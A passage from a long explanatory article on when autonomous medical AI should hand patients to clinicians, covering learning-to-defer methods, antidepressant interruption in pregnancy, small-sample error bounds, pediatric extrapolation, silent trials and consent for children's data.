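The bridging supply has the same value in both columns because she keeps taking her tablets while she waits. A bridging supply would be a poor choice for a medicine that can do lasting harm within days. If two weeks of a wrong renewal were scored at 60, the total would be 10.5, worse than letting the AI renew alone. It also fails if the review doesn't happen before the tablets run out.

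The least certain number in this calculation is *p*. A developer who has tested the system on ten pregnant patients and seen no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 26%. At *p* = 0.26, the AI should defer unless the harm from delay exceeds 22. Using the system's stated confidence or its error rate in other adults as *p* would hide this uncertainty.

### How much harm a gap in treatment does

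The harm from a delay depends on how ill the patient would become without her tablets, and results differ across studies of stopping antidepressants in pregnancy.

Some studies found clear harm from interrupting treatment. In an abstract in *Oral Concurrent Session 1* (2026), Zafman, Zhu and colleagues followed 1,462 privately insured US patients who had depression or anxiety and an active antidepressant prescription as they entered pregnancy. About 82% of them either collected no antidepressants during pregnancy or had a gap of more than 60 days. These patients had 58 mental health emergencies per 1,000 in the first month and 59 in the ninth, compared with 37 and 29 among those who continued. The two groups had used mental health care at similar rates before pregnancy, which makes the comparison fairer. But the first-month figure is hard to interpret, because many women don't yet know they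 are pregnant and some emergencies may have come before the gap in treatment.

Drug Topics' *Confounding by Depression, Not SSRIs, Drives Most Pregnancy Risks* (2026) summarises a review by Wisner and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry. SSRIs are the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline. In one specialist programme, women who stopped their medication relapsed at five times the rate of those who continued. A Danish study found a much smaller increase, about 25%, in psychiatric emergencies. Patients in a specialist programme probably have more severe illness than most, which may explain part of the difference.

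Cesta, Reutfors and colleagues (2024), in *Postpartum Psychiatric Outcomes and Sick Leave After Discontinuing SSRI or SNRI*, found no such harm in 27,773 Swedish women. Those who stopped their antidepressants had no more psychiatric hospital stays, self-harm or sick leave after the birth than those who continued. The study excluded women with severe depression or another recorded psychiatric condition. Women who felt well were probably more likely to stop, which would make stopping look safer than it is. The study also counted outcomes only after childbirth, so it could have missed relapses during pregnancy.

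In *Getting the Facts Straight*, Lewkowitz and Miller, two specialists in high-risk pregnancy, warn that stopping SSRIs abruptly carries a much higher risk of relapse, especially in severe depression. The Swedish study, one of two they cite for this, does not support it. The warning about severe depression still looks right, since the meta-analysis they also cite found the highest relapse risk in women with severe or recurrent illness.

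These studies suggest that an AI should set *D* by the patient's history as well as by the medicine. A gap in treatment could be very harmful for the woman who relapsed in 2022, but may cause little harm beyond withdrawal symptoms for a woman who had one mild episode years ago. Diagnosis matters for other psychiatric drugs too. *Risk of Relapse in Psychotic and Bipolar Disorders After Prenatal Antipsychotic Discontinuation* reports that stopping antipsychotics during pregnancy raised the rate of severe relapse by about 60% in women with psychotic disorders but showed no increase in those with bipolar disorder. The bipolar result is based on only 92 women who stopped, so it doesn't rule out a doubling of the risk.

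All of these studies measured the effects of stopping treatment for weeks or months, but a referral might take three days. Most of the harm from a short delay probably comes from withdrawal symptoms and from patients who give up and never restart.

Renewing the old dose can also be a mistake. According to Drug Topics, pregnancy generally lowers the level of these drugs in the blood, and a third of women who continue treatment still screen positive for depression. An AI that can only repeat the last prescription cannot correct a dose that has become too low, so a clinician needs to review the dose even when the patient gets her tablets on time.

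### Training a system to defer

The formula needs an estimate of *p* and *q* for each patient, and learning to defer is one way to get these from data. Unlike a confidence threshold, which depends only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, learning to defer also models the clinician who would take over, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out. The system can therefore keep a hard case that the clinician would find even harder.

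A well-known example is CoDoC, from a team led by Google researchers. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, described it in a preprint, and Nature Medicine published it in 2023. It works with a finished diagnostic AI that nobody is allowed to change:

1. For each past case, collect the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
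2. For each range of scores, estimate how often the AI and the clinician were right.
3. Mark the ranges where the clinician did better.
4. For a new patient, defer if the score falls in one of those ranges. Otherwise, use the AI's answer.

Suppose the AI was right in 70% of past cases with scores between 40 and 60, and the clinician was right in 85%. The system then defers new cases in that range to the clinician. If the AI was right in 99% of cases scoring below 10 and the clinician in 98%, the AI handles those.

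Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC decided which cases went to the radiologists, callbacks for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. This was a simulation on old records, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the deferred cases.

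Deferring to a person did not always help. The team also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring had almost no benefit, even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective trial in Spain of a simpler kind of deferral. An AI marked low-risk mammograms as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial compared this with standard reading for the same 31,301 women. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But 14.8% more women were called back, more than the trial's limit allowed.

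*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a program trained to choose between the AI, a radiologist and, as a third option, a radiologist who can see the AI's suggestions. On 324 chest X-rays, it reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38% of decisions. The AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI help all scored about 92%, and the ordinary version of the program, which lacks the third option, did no better.

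The result that matters most for unusual patients, though, is that the program did just as well without the image, when it knew only which finding was in question, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung. It had apparently learned which reader was better at each finding, so it would send a baby's X-ray and an adult's to the same reader for the same finding. The researchers also pooled up to ten radiologists into one average reader, which hides any who are especially good with children.

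### Why deferral training fails for missing patients

In its tuberculosis test, CoDoC learned from X-rays of people aged 15 and over, because the original study had excluded younger children. It therefore had no data on whether the AI or the radiologist was better at reading a five-year-old's X-ray.

CoDoC uses only the AI's score to choose between the AI's result and the radiologist, so it would still make that choice for the healthy four-month-old girl whose normal thymus got an abnormality score of 88%. If scores that high are usually correct in adults, a deferral program trained on adults would accept the AI's result without consulting the radiologist.

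Deferral can adapt to a group when its cases are in the data. In the English mammograms, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, although it wasn't given the women's ages. In a US population new to the diagnostic AI, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the AI and the clinicians. But those cases came with the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses, which a developer lacks for a population missing from the data.

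Theoretical work has the same limit. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that developers can see the experts' decisions in training and that the mix of patients stays the same in use. It does not analyse missing decisions or unavailable experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) asks only some of the experts about each training case. That could reserve a paediatric radiologist's time for the few children's scans a developer has, but it cannot help if there are none.

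Until those decisions exist, the developer has to write the handover rule by hand, and the rule should name the right person to take over. Suppose a general radiologist makes errors on 4% of adults' X-rays and 15% of babies', while a paediatric radiologist makes errors on 5% of babies'. A system that assumed the general radiologist had a 4% error rate for every patient would wrongly send babies' X-rays to them instead of to the paediatric radiologist.

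### When the clinician does not know either

Sertraline is fairly well studied in pregnancy. If the patient instead takes a newer medicine whose label has only animal data, there is an evidence gap, and the formula is misleading. When neither the AI nor the clinician can do better than guess, *p* − *q* is about zero, so any delay seems to count against deferring. But the formula includes only errors, and nobody can say which answer would be an error here. Deferring can still help because a clinician can switch her to an older medicine with human data or arrange closer monitoring.

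Deferring anyway gives her access to those options. For such cases, clinicians can also consult ACOG's *Treatment and Management of Mental Health Conditions During Pregnancy and Postpartum* (2023), a guideline from the US obstetricians' college that includes ungraded "Good Practice Points" where the evidence is too weak for a formal recommendation. But an unsure clinician may stop the medicine simply because stopping feels safer.

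Acting with disclosure is faster. The AI tells the patient that no human data exist and lets her choose whether to continue. This respects her right to decide, but a tap on a screen does not show whether she understood the warning or skipped past it because she had only two tablets left. Companies could also use disclosure to shift responsibility onto patients. It seems acceptable for a bridging supply when stopping the drug is risky, but much less acceptable for a 90-day renewal.

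Shared decision-making takes longer but works best when evidence is missing. The clinician explains the options and what is known about each, the patient explains what matters to her, and they decide together. Drug Topics describes a fact box that Wisner and colleagues offer for this purpose. The box shows that 74 of 100 pregnant patients treated with medication for depression stayed well, and that birth defects occur in 3 of 100 pregnancies without antidepressants and 3.2 of 100 with them. A box for the newer medicine would list several of these numbers as "not known", which is still more useful to a patient than a vague warning.

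According to the review, such conversations rarely happen outside specialist psychiatric clinics for pregnancy, so a patient referred to a family doctor may get just a quick yes or no. The AI could help by filling in the fact box from reliable sources and sending it with the handover.

When the patient is a child, a parent normally gives legal consent, and the clinician also seeks the child's assent, meaning the agreement of someone too young to consent alone. A ten-year-old who hates how a medicine makes her feel might tell a doctor, but she has no chance to say so if her father fills in an online form. Software may also struggle to tell whether the adult is her legal guardian. In many US states, teenagers can consent to some kinds of care themselves, so a system that automatically copied in a parent could breach their confidentiality.

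Consent doesn't solve the testing problem either. A parent may reasonably accept an uncertain medicine after talking to a paediatrician, but if the medicine comes from a system with an unknown error rate in children, the parent also accepts the risk that the system is wrong, and nobody can tell them how large that risk is.

### Exclude untested groups or serve them?

One side of the main dispute holds that an autonomous system should exclude any patient group it has not been tested on. Its errors in that group could be frequent and go unnoticed, and patients cannot consent to an unmeasured risk. Exclusions, such as Nolla's rules on age and pregnancy, are also simple to write and audit.

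Opponents of exclusion reply that turning patients away can harm them too. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which the law professor Michelle Mello cites clinician shortages and cost as reasons to take the Doctronic pilot seriously. People who already struggle to see a doctor benefit least from being told to see one. Exclusion can also perpetuate itself, as it did when drug trials left out pregnant women. If an AI turns away every pregnant patient, its use generates no data on treating them that could fill the gap in its training.

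Much of the disagreement depends on what happens to the people who are turned away. Take the earlier error rates of 10% for the AI and 4% for the clinician, with an error again costing 100. Suppose that a patient who never reaches a clinician suffers a harm of 30, and that a share *f* of excluded patients never do. Ignoring delays for the rest, exclusion costs

(1 − *f*) × 4 + *f* × 30

Letting the AI act causes 10 units of harm, so exclusion is better only if fewer than about 23% of patients are lost. But if the AI's error rate were 26%, which ten error-free test cases cannot rule out, exclusion would be better if fewer than about 85% were lost. The two sides could agree on every value judgement and still disagree, because nobody has measured the AI's error rate or the share of patients lost.

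A developer can avoid part of the dispute by excluding a group, such as pregnant patients, from autonomous decisions but not from the service. The AI collects the history, checks for emergencies and hands the patient over to a clinician. It also records the decision it would have made so that researchers can compare it with the clinician's. This seems the best default wherever a clinician is available soon. Where no clinician can take over, this approach doesn't work, and the argument for carefully limited autonomous care is strongest.

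When an AI serves an untested group, someone must also be accountable for its mistakes. Mello noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, that there was little information on how well the system performed, and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The office also says that no exclusion is permanent, but that it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

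### When the reviewer trusts the AI too much

A handover protects the patient only if the clinician thinks independently. Suppose the clinician in the sertraline example errs on 4% of cases when working alone, but copies the AI's suggestion half the time without checking it. The suggestion is wrong in 10% of cases, so the clinician's error rate rises to 7%:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07

The benefit of deferring is now half what it was, so handing over is worse than letting the AI act if the harm from the delay exceeds 3.

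Explaining the AI's advice may not help clinicians judge it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews studies in which almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. It also describes an experiment in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues write that human oversight is especially fallible under time pressure.

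The sample handover note above therefore leaves out the AI's opinion, so the clinician can decide before seeing what the AI would have done. Withholding the opinion has a drawback, since radiologists in the data that Sun and colleagues used did better with AI help on some findings. But the drawback is smaller for patients from a population missing from the AI's training, because its opinion is least reliable for them.

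### When the review queue is full

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that clinicians in busy settings are already overloaded and often reluctant to spend time on AI systems. Suppose a clinic can review 60 deferred cases a day and the AI sends 66. After 50 working days, the backlog is 300 cases, or a five-day wait. The woman with four tablets left would run out before anyone read her note. Urgent cases need their own queue, and before the clinic switches on its detectors, it has to estimate how many false alarms they will produce.

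The mix of cases in the queue can also affect the reviewer's accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods in *Too Much of the Same*, using chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. Sending more of the rare cases to a person is sensible, but it makes them more common in the reviewer's queue than among all cases.

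To see whether that matters, the researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on that type than people who saw an even mix, possibly because they doubted that so many answers in a row could be the same. The participants were lay people sorting galaxies, so the result may not carry over to radiologists. But it suggests that a clinic should measure reviewers' error rates on the cases they receive, instead of assuming those rates match the ones in ordinary work.

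An overloaded queue also creates a bad incentive. As waits grow, *D* rises, and the formula has the AI act alone more often. A company could cut its reviewers, let the queue lengthen and then use the delays to justify more autonomy. Regulators can prevent this by setting a maximum waiting time in the agreement and calculating *D* from that. If the company cannot keep waits within that limit, the system should stop accepting new requests that are likely to need review and tell those patients at once, so they have time to go elsewhere.

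## Testing an AI on populations with few patients

Measuring how often the AI is wrong about untested groups would help settle the dispute over whether to exclude or serve them. This is hard because the patients needed for the test are the same ones missing from the training data. Developers have several ways to learn more from a few patients, but each depends on assumptions that need checking.

### Three things to measure

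An AI that will encounter pregnant patients needs three separate results for them:

- **Accuracy in the group.** How often is the AI right when it decides for a pregnant patient?
- **Detection.** How often does the eligibility rule or detector notice that a patient is pregnant?
- **Outcome after handover.** How often does a flagged patient reach a clinician in time and get the right care?

A good overall result doesn't show that an AI works for a small group of patients. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients are pregnant and should see a clinician. The AI flags 80 of them, 60 of those reach a clinician in time, and 57 get the right treatment. The system has failed 43 of the 100. If it handles the other 9,900 patients correctly, its overall success rate is still 99.57%, and it would be 99% even if all 100 pregnant patients had come to harm. A company could therefore meet a condition like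 Utah's for reducing physician review based only on the results for its other patients.

### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose an AI makes no errors on *n* patients from the group. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

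*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without an error | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The shortcut overstates the bound for very small samples. For 10 cases it gives 30%, and the exact formula gives 26%.)

Even a good system will often fail this test. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If it makes one error, the developer needs about 473 cases in total to support the same 1% bound, and about 628 if it makes two.

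The test cases must also include sick children, because 300 healthy children can show only how often an AI raises false alarms, not how often it misses disease. Several images of one child do not count as independent cases, and neither do the same children in a second study. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of tools built for adults, but those studies used only 16 different groups of children, the smallest of which had 30.

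A disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people has about 3,400 patients in the United States. A hospital that sees 500,000 different people a year would have about five of them among its patients, so collecting 300 cases would take 60 years, or one year across 60 such hospitals. For a disease with 1,000 patients in the country, the developer would need nearly a third of them to reach 300 cases.

### Autonomous eye exams in young people

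*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports ACCESS, the best trial of an autonomous AI in a group outside its label. The trial tested IDx-DR, which the FDA has authorised only for people aged 22 and over, in 164 patients aged 8 to 21 (average 15) at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. All had diabetes and were due for an eye exam, and none had known eye disease.

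The researchers randomly assigned 81 of them to an AI exam during that clinic visit. The other 83 got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to get one. The researchers followed both groups for six months. They left one referred patient out of the analysis because he or she had also joined another eye study.

| | AI exam in the clinic | Referral |
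|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye exam | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Had a positive result | 25 | 0 |
| Went to an eye care provider after referral | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |

This is strong evidence about access. The difference in completed exams is far too large to be due to chance, and the referred patients had more encouragement than a clinic normally gives. But the difference comes as much from having a camera in the room as from the AI. A clinic that took the same photographs and sent them to a human reader might also examine nearly everyone. The researchers did not test this, but they recommend that future studies do.

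The follow-up rates are harder to compare because patients in the group with the 64% rate had just heard that they had eye disease, while those in the group with the 22% rate had heard only that they were due for a routine exam. Both groups made about the same number of specialist visits (16 and 18). The AI's advantage was in sending patients who were more likely to need a specialist.

The trial provides much less evidence about accuracy. One retina specialist reviewed all the AI group's photographs as a safety check, and the researchers used that review to estimate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. The AI flagged 25 of 81 patients, so about 10 were true positives and 15 were false alarms, with no misses. With only ten sick patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. An earlier study by the same group put the AI's sensitivity in young people at 85.7%, or one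 miss in seven. A tool with that sensitivity would catch all ten about 21% of the time, so the two results are compatible, and the lower one is the safer basis for planning.

False alarms are a clearer problem. In adults, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. So the AI seems to miss disease about as often in young people as in adults, but it seems to raise false alarms about twice as often in young people.

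Later results come mainly from a different product. *CHILDSTAR* tested Cybersight AI, from the eye charity Orbis, on 1,274 people aged 3 to 26 with diabetes in Dhaka, Bangladesh. For disease serious enough to refer, sensitivity was 84.2% and specificity was 98.9%. Those percentages imply that only about 19 of the 1,274 had such disease and the AI caught 16 of them. With so few cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 67.8% to 100%.

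The Baltimore team has also run a larger trial, ACCESS 2. According to CenterWatch's *ACCESS 2*, the team planned to recruit 500 people aged 8 to 21 and compare the AI's results with a consensus of retina specialists, which is a better check than one reader. DecenTrialz's *ACCESS 2* lists September 2026 as the expected completion date, and the main results do not seem to be out yet.

Few studies have measured what happens after the handover. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* screened 468 records and found six usable studies. The most informative trial, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, took place in Rwanda. Researchers gave 275 patients whom an AI had marked for referral their results either immediately or after a human had graded the images. Of the patients told immediately, 51.5%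 went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Faster results probably helped, though the difference was only just statistically significant, and nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still did not go.

### Recruiting more of the group

The most direct remedy is to find more patients from the group. At the rate in Dhaka, a developer would have to screen about 20,000 young people to find 300 with serious eye disease. Inviting patients who already have a diagnosis is much quicker. *Neuroretinal Layer Thinning on OCT Imaging and Hemoglobin A1c in Youth*, a substudy of ACCESS 2, added 15 participants with known or likely retinal disease to those it recruited as usual.

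A test set with extra sick patients makes positive results look more reliable than they are. In Dhaka, about 16 of the AI's 30 positive results (53%) were correct. In a test set where half the patients had serious disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make nearly 99% of positive results correct. A developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity from such a test, then recalculate the share of correct positives for the clinic where the AI will work.

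Sensitivity can also come out too high when it is measured on patients with a known diagnosis, because they often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. An autonomous exam most needs to catch early, undiagnosed cases, and a developer can find those only by screening.

### Borrowing from adults

Drug regulators have faced the same shortage of children to study for decades. The current guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which the FDA published as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), explains when a company may use evidence from adults or older children so that it has to study fewer children.

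The company first compares the disease, what the body does with the drug, and the response to treatment in adults and children. It then writes a plan for filling the remaining gaps. If the two groups are very similar, it may only need to show that children's blood levels of the drug match those that work in adults, but if the similarity is weak, it may need a randomised trial.

Under the guideline, similarity is a matter of degree and can hold for only part of a disease. Heart failure, for example, mostly has different causes in children and adults, but when it comes from dilated cardiomyopathy, a stretched and weakened heart muscle, it is similar in both. Age can also rule out borrowing adult results. If babies under six months lack the receptor a drug acts on, adult results cannot show that the drug works in them.

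The guideline also covers statistical borrowing, in which adult results count towards the children's estimate at a reduced weight. One method it names is the power prior. If *θ* is the error rate in children, *D* the children's results and *D*₀ the adults', then

*p*(*θ* | *D*, *D*₀) ∝ *L*(*θ* | *D*) × *L*(*θ* | *D*₀)^*a* × *p*₀(*θ*)

Here *L* is the likelihood, meaning how well a given error rate explains the results, and *p*₀ is the belief before any data. The weight *a* runs from 0, which ignores the adults, to 1, which counts each adult as a child. With a weight of 0.1, 1,000 adults count as 100 children, and statisticians call this 100 the effective sample size.

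Suppose an AI missed the disease in 20 of 1,000 sick adults and 2 of 20 sick children. Starting from a belief that treats every error rate as equally likely, the results are:

| Weight on adults | Adults counted | Estimated miss rate in children | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The children's own results are the same in every row, but a company could show a miss rate below 5% by choosing a weight above about 0.23. The guideline calls finding that point a tipping point analysis. A clinician can then judge whether about 230 adults should count alongside 20 children who had five times the adult miss rate. The guideline recommends fixing the borrowing method in advance and always reporting an analysis of the children's data alone.

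Another method uses the data to reduce the borrowing. A mixture prior combines two starting beliefs, one that children resemble the adults and one that is vague. The children's results then shift weight between them. If both start at 50% in this example and the vague belief allows any miss rate from 0% to 100%, five misses in 20 children would cut the weight on the adult belief to about 0.1%. But two misses would raise it to 55%, because the vague belief puts most of its weight on miss rates that nobody would expect. If the vague belief covers only 0% to 30%, the same two misses cut the weight to 27%. The guideline warns about this effect. With so few children, a moderate difference from adults is easy to overlook.

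E11A was written for drugs, but an AI developer could make a similar case for borrowing. I think the developer would have to show four things:

1. The disease looks the same in the input. Lung nodules fail this condition.
2. The finding has the same meaning. The heart-to-chest ratio fails this one in newborns.
3. The equipment produces the same kind of input, including the radiation dose and the file format.
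4. The same action should follow, at about the same cost if it is wrong.

Detecting brain bleeds in children over six probably meets the first two conditions. Even then, the developer has less information than a drug company, because pharmacologists often know how a drug works, while nobody may know which features of an image a network relies on.

Borrowed data can also predict one measure well and another badly. The adult trial of IDx-DR would have predicted the system's sensitivity in young people quite well. But pooling the trial's roughly 634 adults without the disease, at full weight, with the 71 young people without it in ACCESS gives a specificity of about 90%, whereas specificity in the young people alone was 79%.

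### Hiding a group during training

To test a detector, a developer needs patients it has never encountered. If the data contain some children, the developer can create that situation:

1. Remove every child from the training data.
2. Train the model and its detector on the adults who remain.
3. Set the detector's threshold using other adults.
4. Run the detector on the children, and count how many it flags.
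5. Count how many of the unflagged children the model gets wrong.

Step 5 matters because a child the detector misses comes to no harm if the model reads the case correctly. The 3/*n* rule also applies here, so even if the detector flags all 60 hidden children, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

The intensive-care study described earlier used this design. If the hidden children come from the same hospital as the adults, the detector is also less likely to react to a different scanner instead of the patient.

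Hiding a group completely is difficult. A developer who removes every patient with a pregnancy code will leave in the women whose pregnancies nobody recorded, and the detector will learn to treat them as familiar. The test also needs some patients from the group, so it cannot directly assess a detector for a population with no cases. The developer can instead hide other groups, such as teenagers and then children aged 6 to 10, and check whether detection improves as the hidden group becomes less like adults. The trend gives some reason to expect a particular level of performance on babies, but that is still a guess.

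If the developer then adds the children back to the training data and trains a final model on everyone, the test results apply only to the earlier model. They are still evidence about the method, but the final model needs its own check on unusual inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that developers document such a check, including images of anatomy outside the training data, before the AI influences care.

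### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI runs on real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its output and it does not affect care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025, and *STEP* (2026) notes that they came from 16 countries. Most of the studies reported standard accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the AI's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. There is no formal guidance yet on how to run a silent trial, but according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing some.

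This design exposed a model's failure at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which babies with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, because the model marked every kidney as blocked.

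The new patients were younger than the original ones, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, so age was an obvious possible explanation. But when the researchers gave the model each baby's age and the side of the affected kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. If the original model had been acting alone, it would have given every baby a positive result, and a team that blamed age might have spent months collecting images of younger babies.

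Kwong and colleagues also checked subgroups and reported 100% sensitivity in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the second trial had only six images of blocked kidneys from girls. Even if they came from six different girls, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. Intervals like this are a known problem when researchers estimate uncertainty by resampling their own cases, because resampling six successes can only produce successes.

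A silent trial is also the best way to find out how many patients from a missing group come to a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often patients fall outside the groups a model supports. A clinic can use that count to work out how many clinicians it needs for handovers.

The design is slow for small groups. If 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients a year are pregnant, it takes three years to observe 300. Testing is quicker at specialist hospitals. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. The program being tested predicts how long heart patients will stay. But a children's hospital sees sicker children than a general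 clinic does, so its results may not apply to general clinics.

A silent trial cannot measure what happens after a handover, because nobody receives one. Measuring that requires a live test with a safeguard, such as the specialist who reviewed every photograph in ACCESS. The organisers of a silent trial also have to decide beforehand what to do if the AI flags a likely emergency that the clinicians have missed. Withholding the alert keeps the AI from influencing care during the trial, but it could seriously harm the patient. A reasonable compromise would be to have an independent person who can see the alerts and step in.

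### Simulated patients and synthetic records

When there are too few real patients to test an AI on, developers can use simulated patients or synthetic records. A simulated patient is an actor or a language model that follows a script. For example, it might play a woman who requests lisinopril and mentions a late period only if the AI asks. A synthetic record is an artificial file or image, usually produced by a model trained on real ones.

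Simulated patients are good for testing behaviour that the developer can specify. A thousand scripted conversations can show whether the AI asks about pregnancy, whether it stops when the answer is yes, and whether the handover note contains the deadline. A developer can run them overnight, after every software update, without putting anyone at risk.

Simulated patients are poor at revealing medical facts that their makers left out. A developer who doesn't know that babies have a large thymus won't include one in a simulated X-ray, so an AI that mistakes the thymus for pneumonia will pass the test. A simulated patient with phaeochromocytoma will have the textbook symptoms, while a real one may have only high blood pressure. If the same company writes the eligibility rules and the test scripts, both will probably have the same gaps.

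Synthetic records do not increase the sample size either. Suppose a program learns from 20 real children's X-rays and generates 10,000 new ones, and the AI reads all of them correctly. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, but that bound applies to X-rays the program generates. The evidence about real children still comes from only 20 of them. I would use synthetic records to find faults, but never to certify an error rate.

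### When doctors disagree on the right answer

Testing on real patients can measure an AI's accuracy only if someone knows the right answer, and for small groups that answer is often unreliable. In the studies that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, the answer for thyroid nodules came from laboratory examination of tissue, for some spinal fractures from agreement among three paediatric radiologists, and for some chest X-rays from a single radiologist. In at least three studies, it was unclear who had marked up the children's images.

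The eye exam studies also judged the AI against different standards. The adult trial of IDx-DR compared it with a specialist reading centre that had wider photographs and a three-dimensional scan of the retina. ACCESS used one specialist who looked at the same photographs as the AI, and CHILDSTAR used an optometrist. Some of the difference between a specificity of 79% in Baltimore and 99% in Dhaka may therefore come from the graders rather than the software.

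Experts may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the case has more than one reasonable answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) sets out what a study should report when an AI grades another AI, and its advice would suit any test of this kind. Researchers should state which kind of disagreement they have, keep the original ratings, and report results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed.

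Suppose three obstetricians review the same 100 medication requests from pregnant patients. They agree on 70 and split on 30. The AI matches them on 66 of the 70 and sides with the majority on 18 of the 30, so its accuracy measured against the majority is 84%. If its answer had the support of at least one obstetrician in 28 of the 30, its accuracy could also be reported as 94%. The 66 out of 70 is the most trustworthy figure. For the split cases, it would be more useful to know how often the AI recognised that the answer was uncertain and handed the patient over.

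*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) adds that reviewers should see only the records that existed at the time of the decision, and that researchers should not automatically count unclear cases as negative. The second point matters a lot for rare diseases, because if an AI flags a patient whose disease nobody has confirmed yet, counting that patient as healthy records a correct warning as a false alarm.

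Agreement with experts proves little when the medical evidence is missing. Three obstetricians may all stop a new drug out of caution, and an AI that copies them would score 100%. E11A similarly says of drugs that expert opinion is generally not enough unless someone has assessed the evidence behind it. The only way to check is to follow the patients and compare their outcomes, which is again limited by the shortage of cases.

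### Consent to using children's data

Every design except scripted simulation uses data from real patients. A parent gives permission to use a child's data, and the child may later disagree. Vijaytha Murali, Alyssa Burgart and colleagues at Stanford wrote ACCEPT-AI, a set of recommendations on this problem. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Stanford Ethicists Developing Guidelines for the Safe Inclusion of Pediatric Data*, Burgart argues that researchers need to plan for what happens if a child grows up and wants the data removed. Murali points out that data is difficult to retrieve once it is in an algorithm. European law lets people withdraw their data afterwards, but the United States has no concrete legal mechanism for this.

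Removing a child's data from a test set is much easier than removing it from a trained model. The model never learned from the record, so the developer only has to delete it and recalculate the error rate. A family might refuse to let a company train on their daughter's scans but allow their use in a test, so it makes sense to ask for the two permissions separately. Each withdrawal still weakens a small study. If one of 20 children drops out, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after an error-free test rises from about 13.9% to 14.6%.

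ACCEPT-AI also calls for age transparency, which means researchers state the ages of the people whose data went into an algorithm. Murali and Burgart worry that mixing adult and child data without labels will hide poor performance in children. For rare diseases, age transparency conflicts with privacy, because an exact age, a hospital and a diagnosis that only five local people have could identify a child. Age bands can help, but they should be narrow in infancy, when the body changes fastest. For an AI that reads chest X-rays, "under 18" is too wide a band to be useful, but "under 2" is narrow enough.

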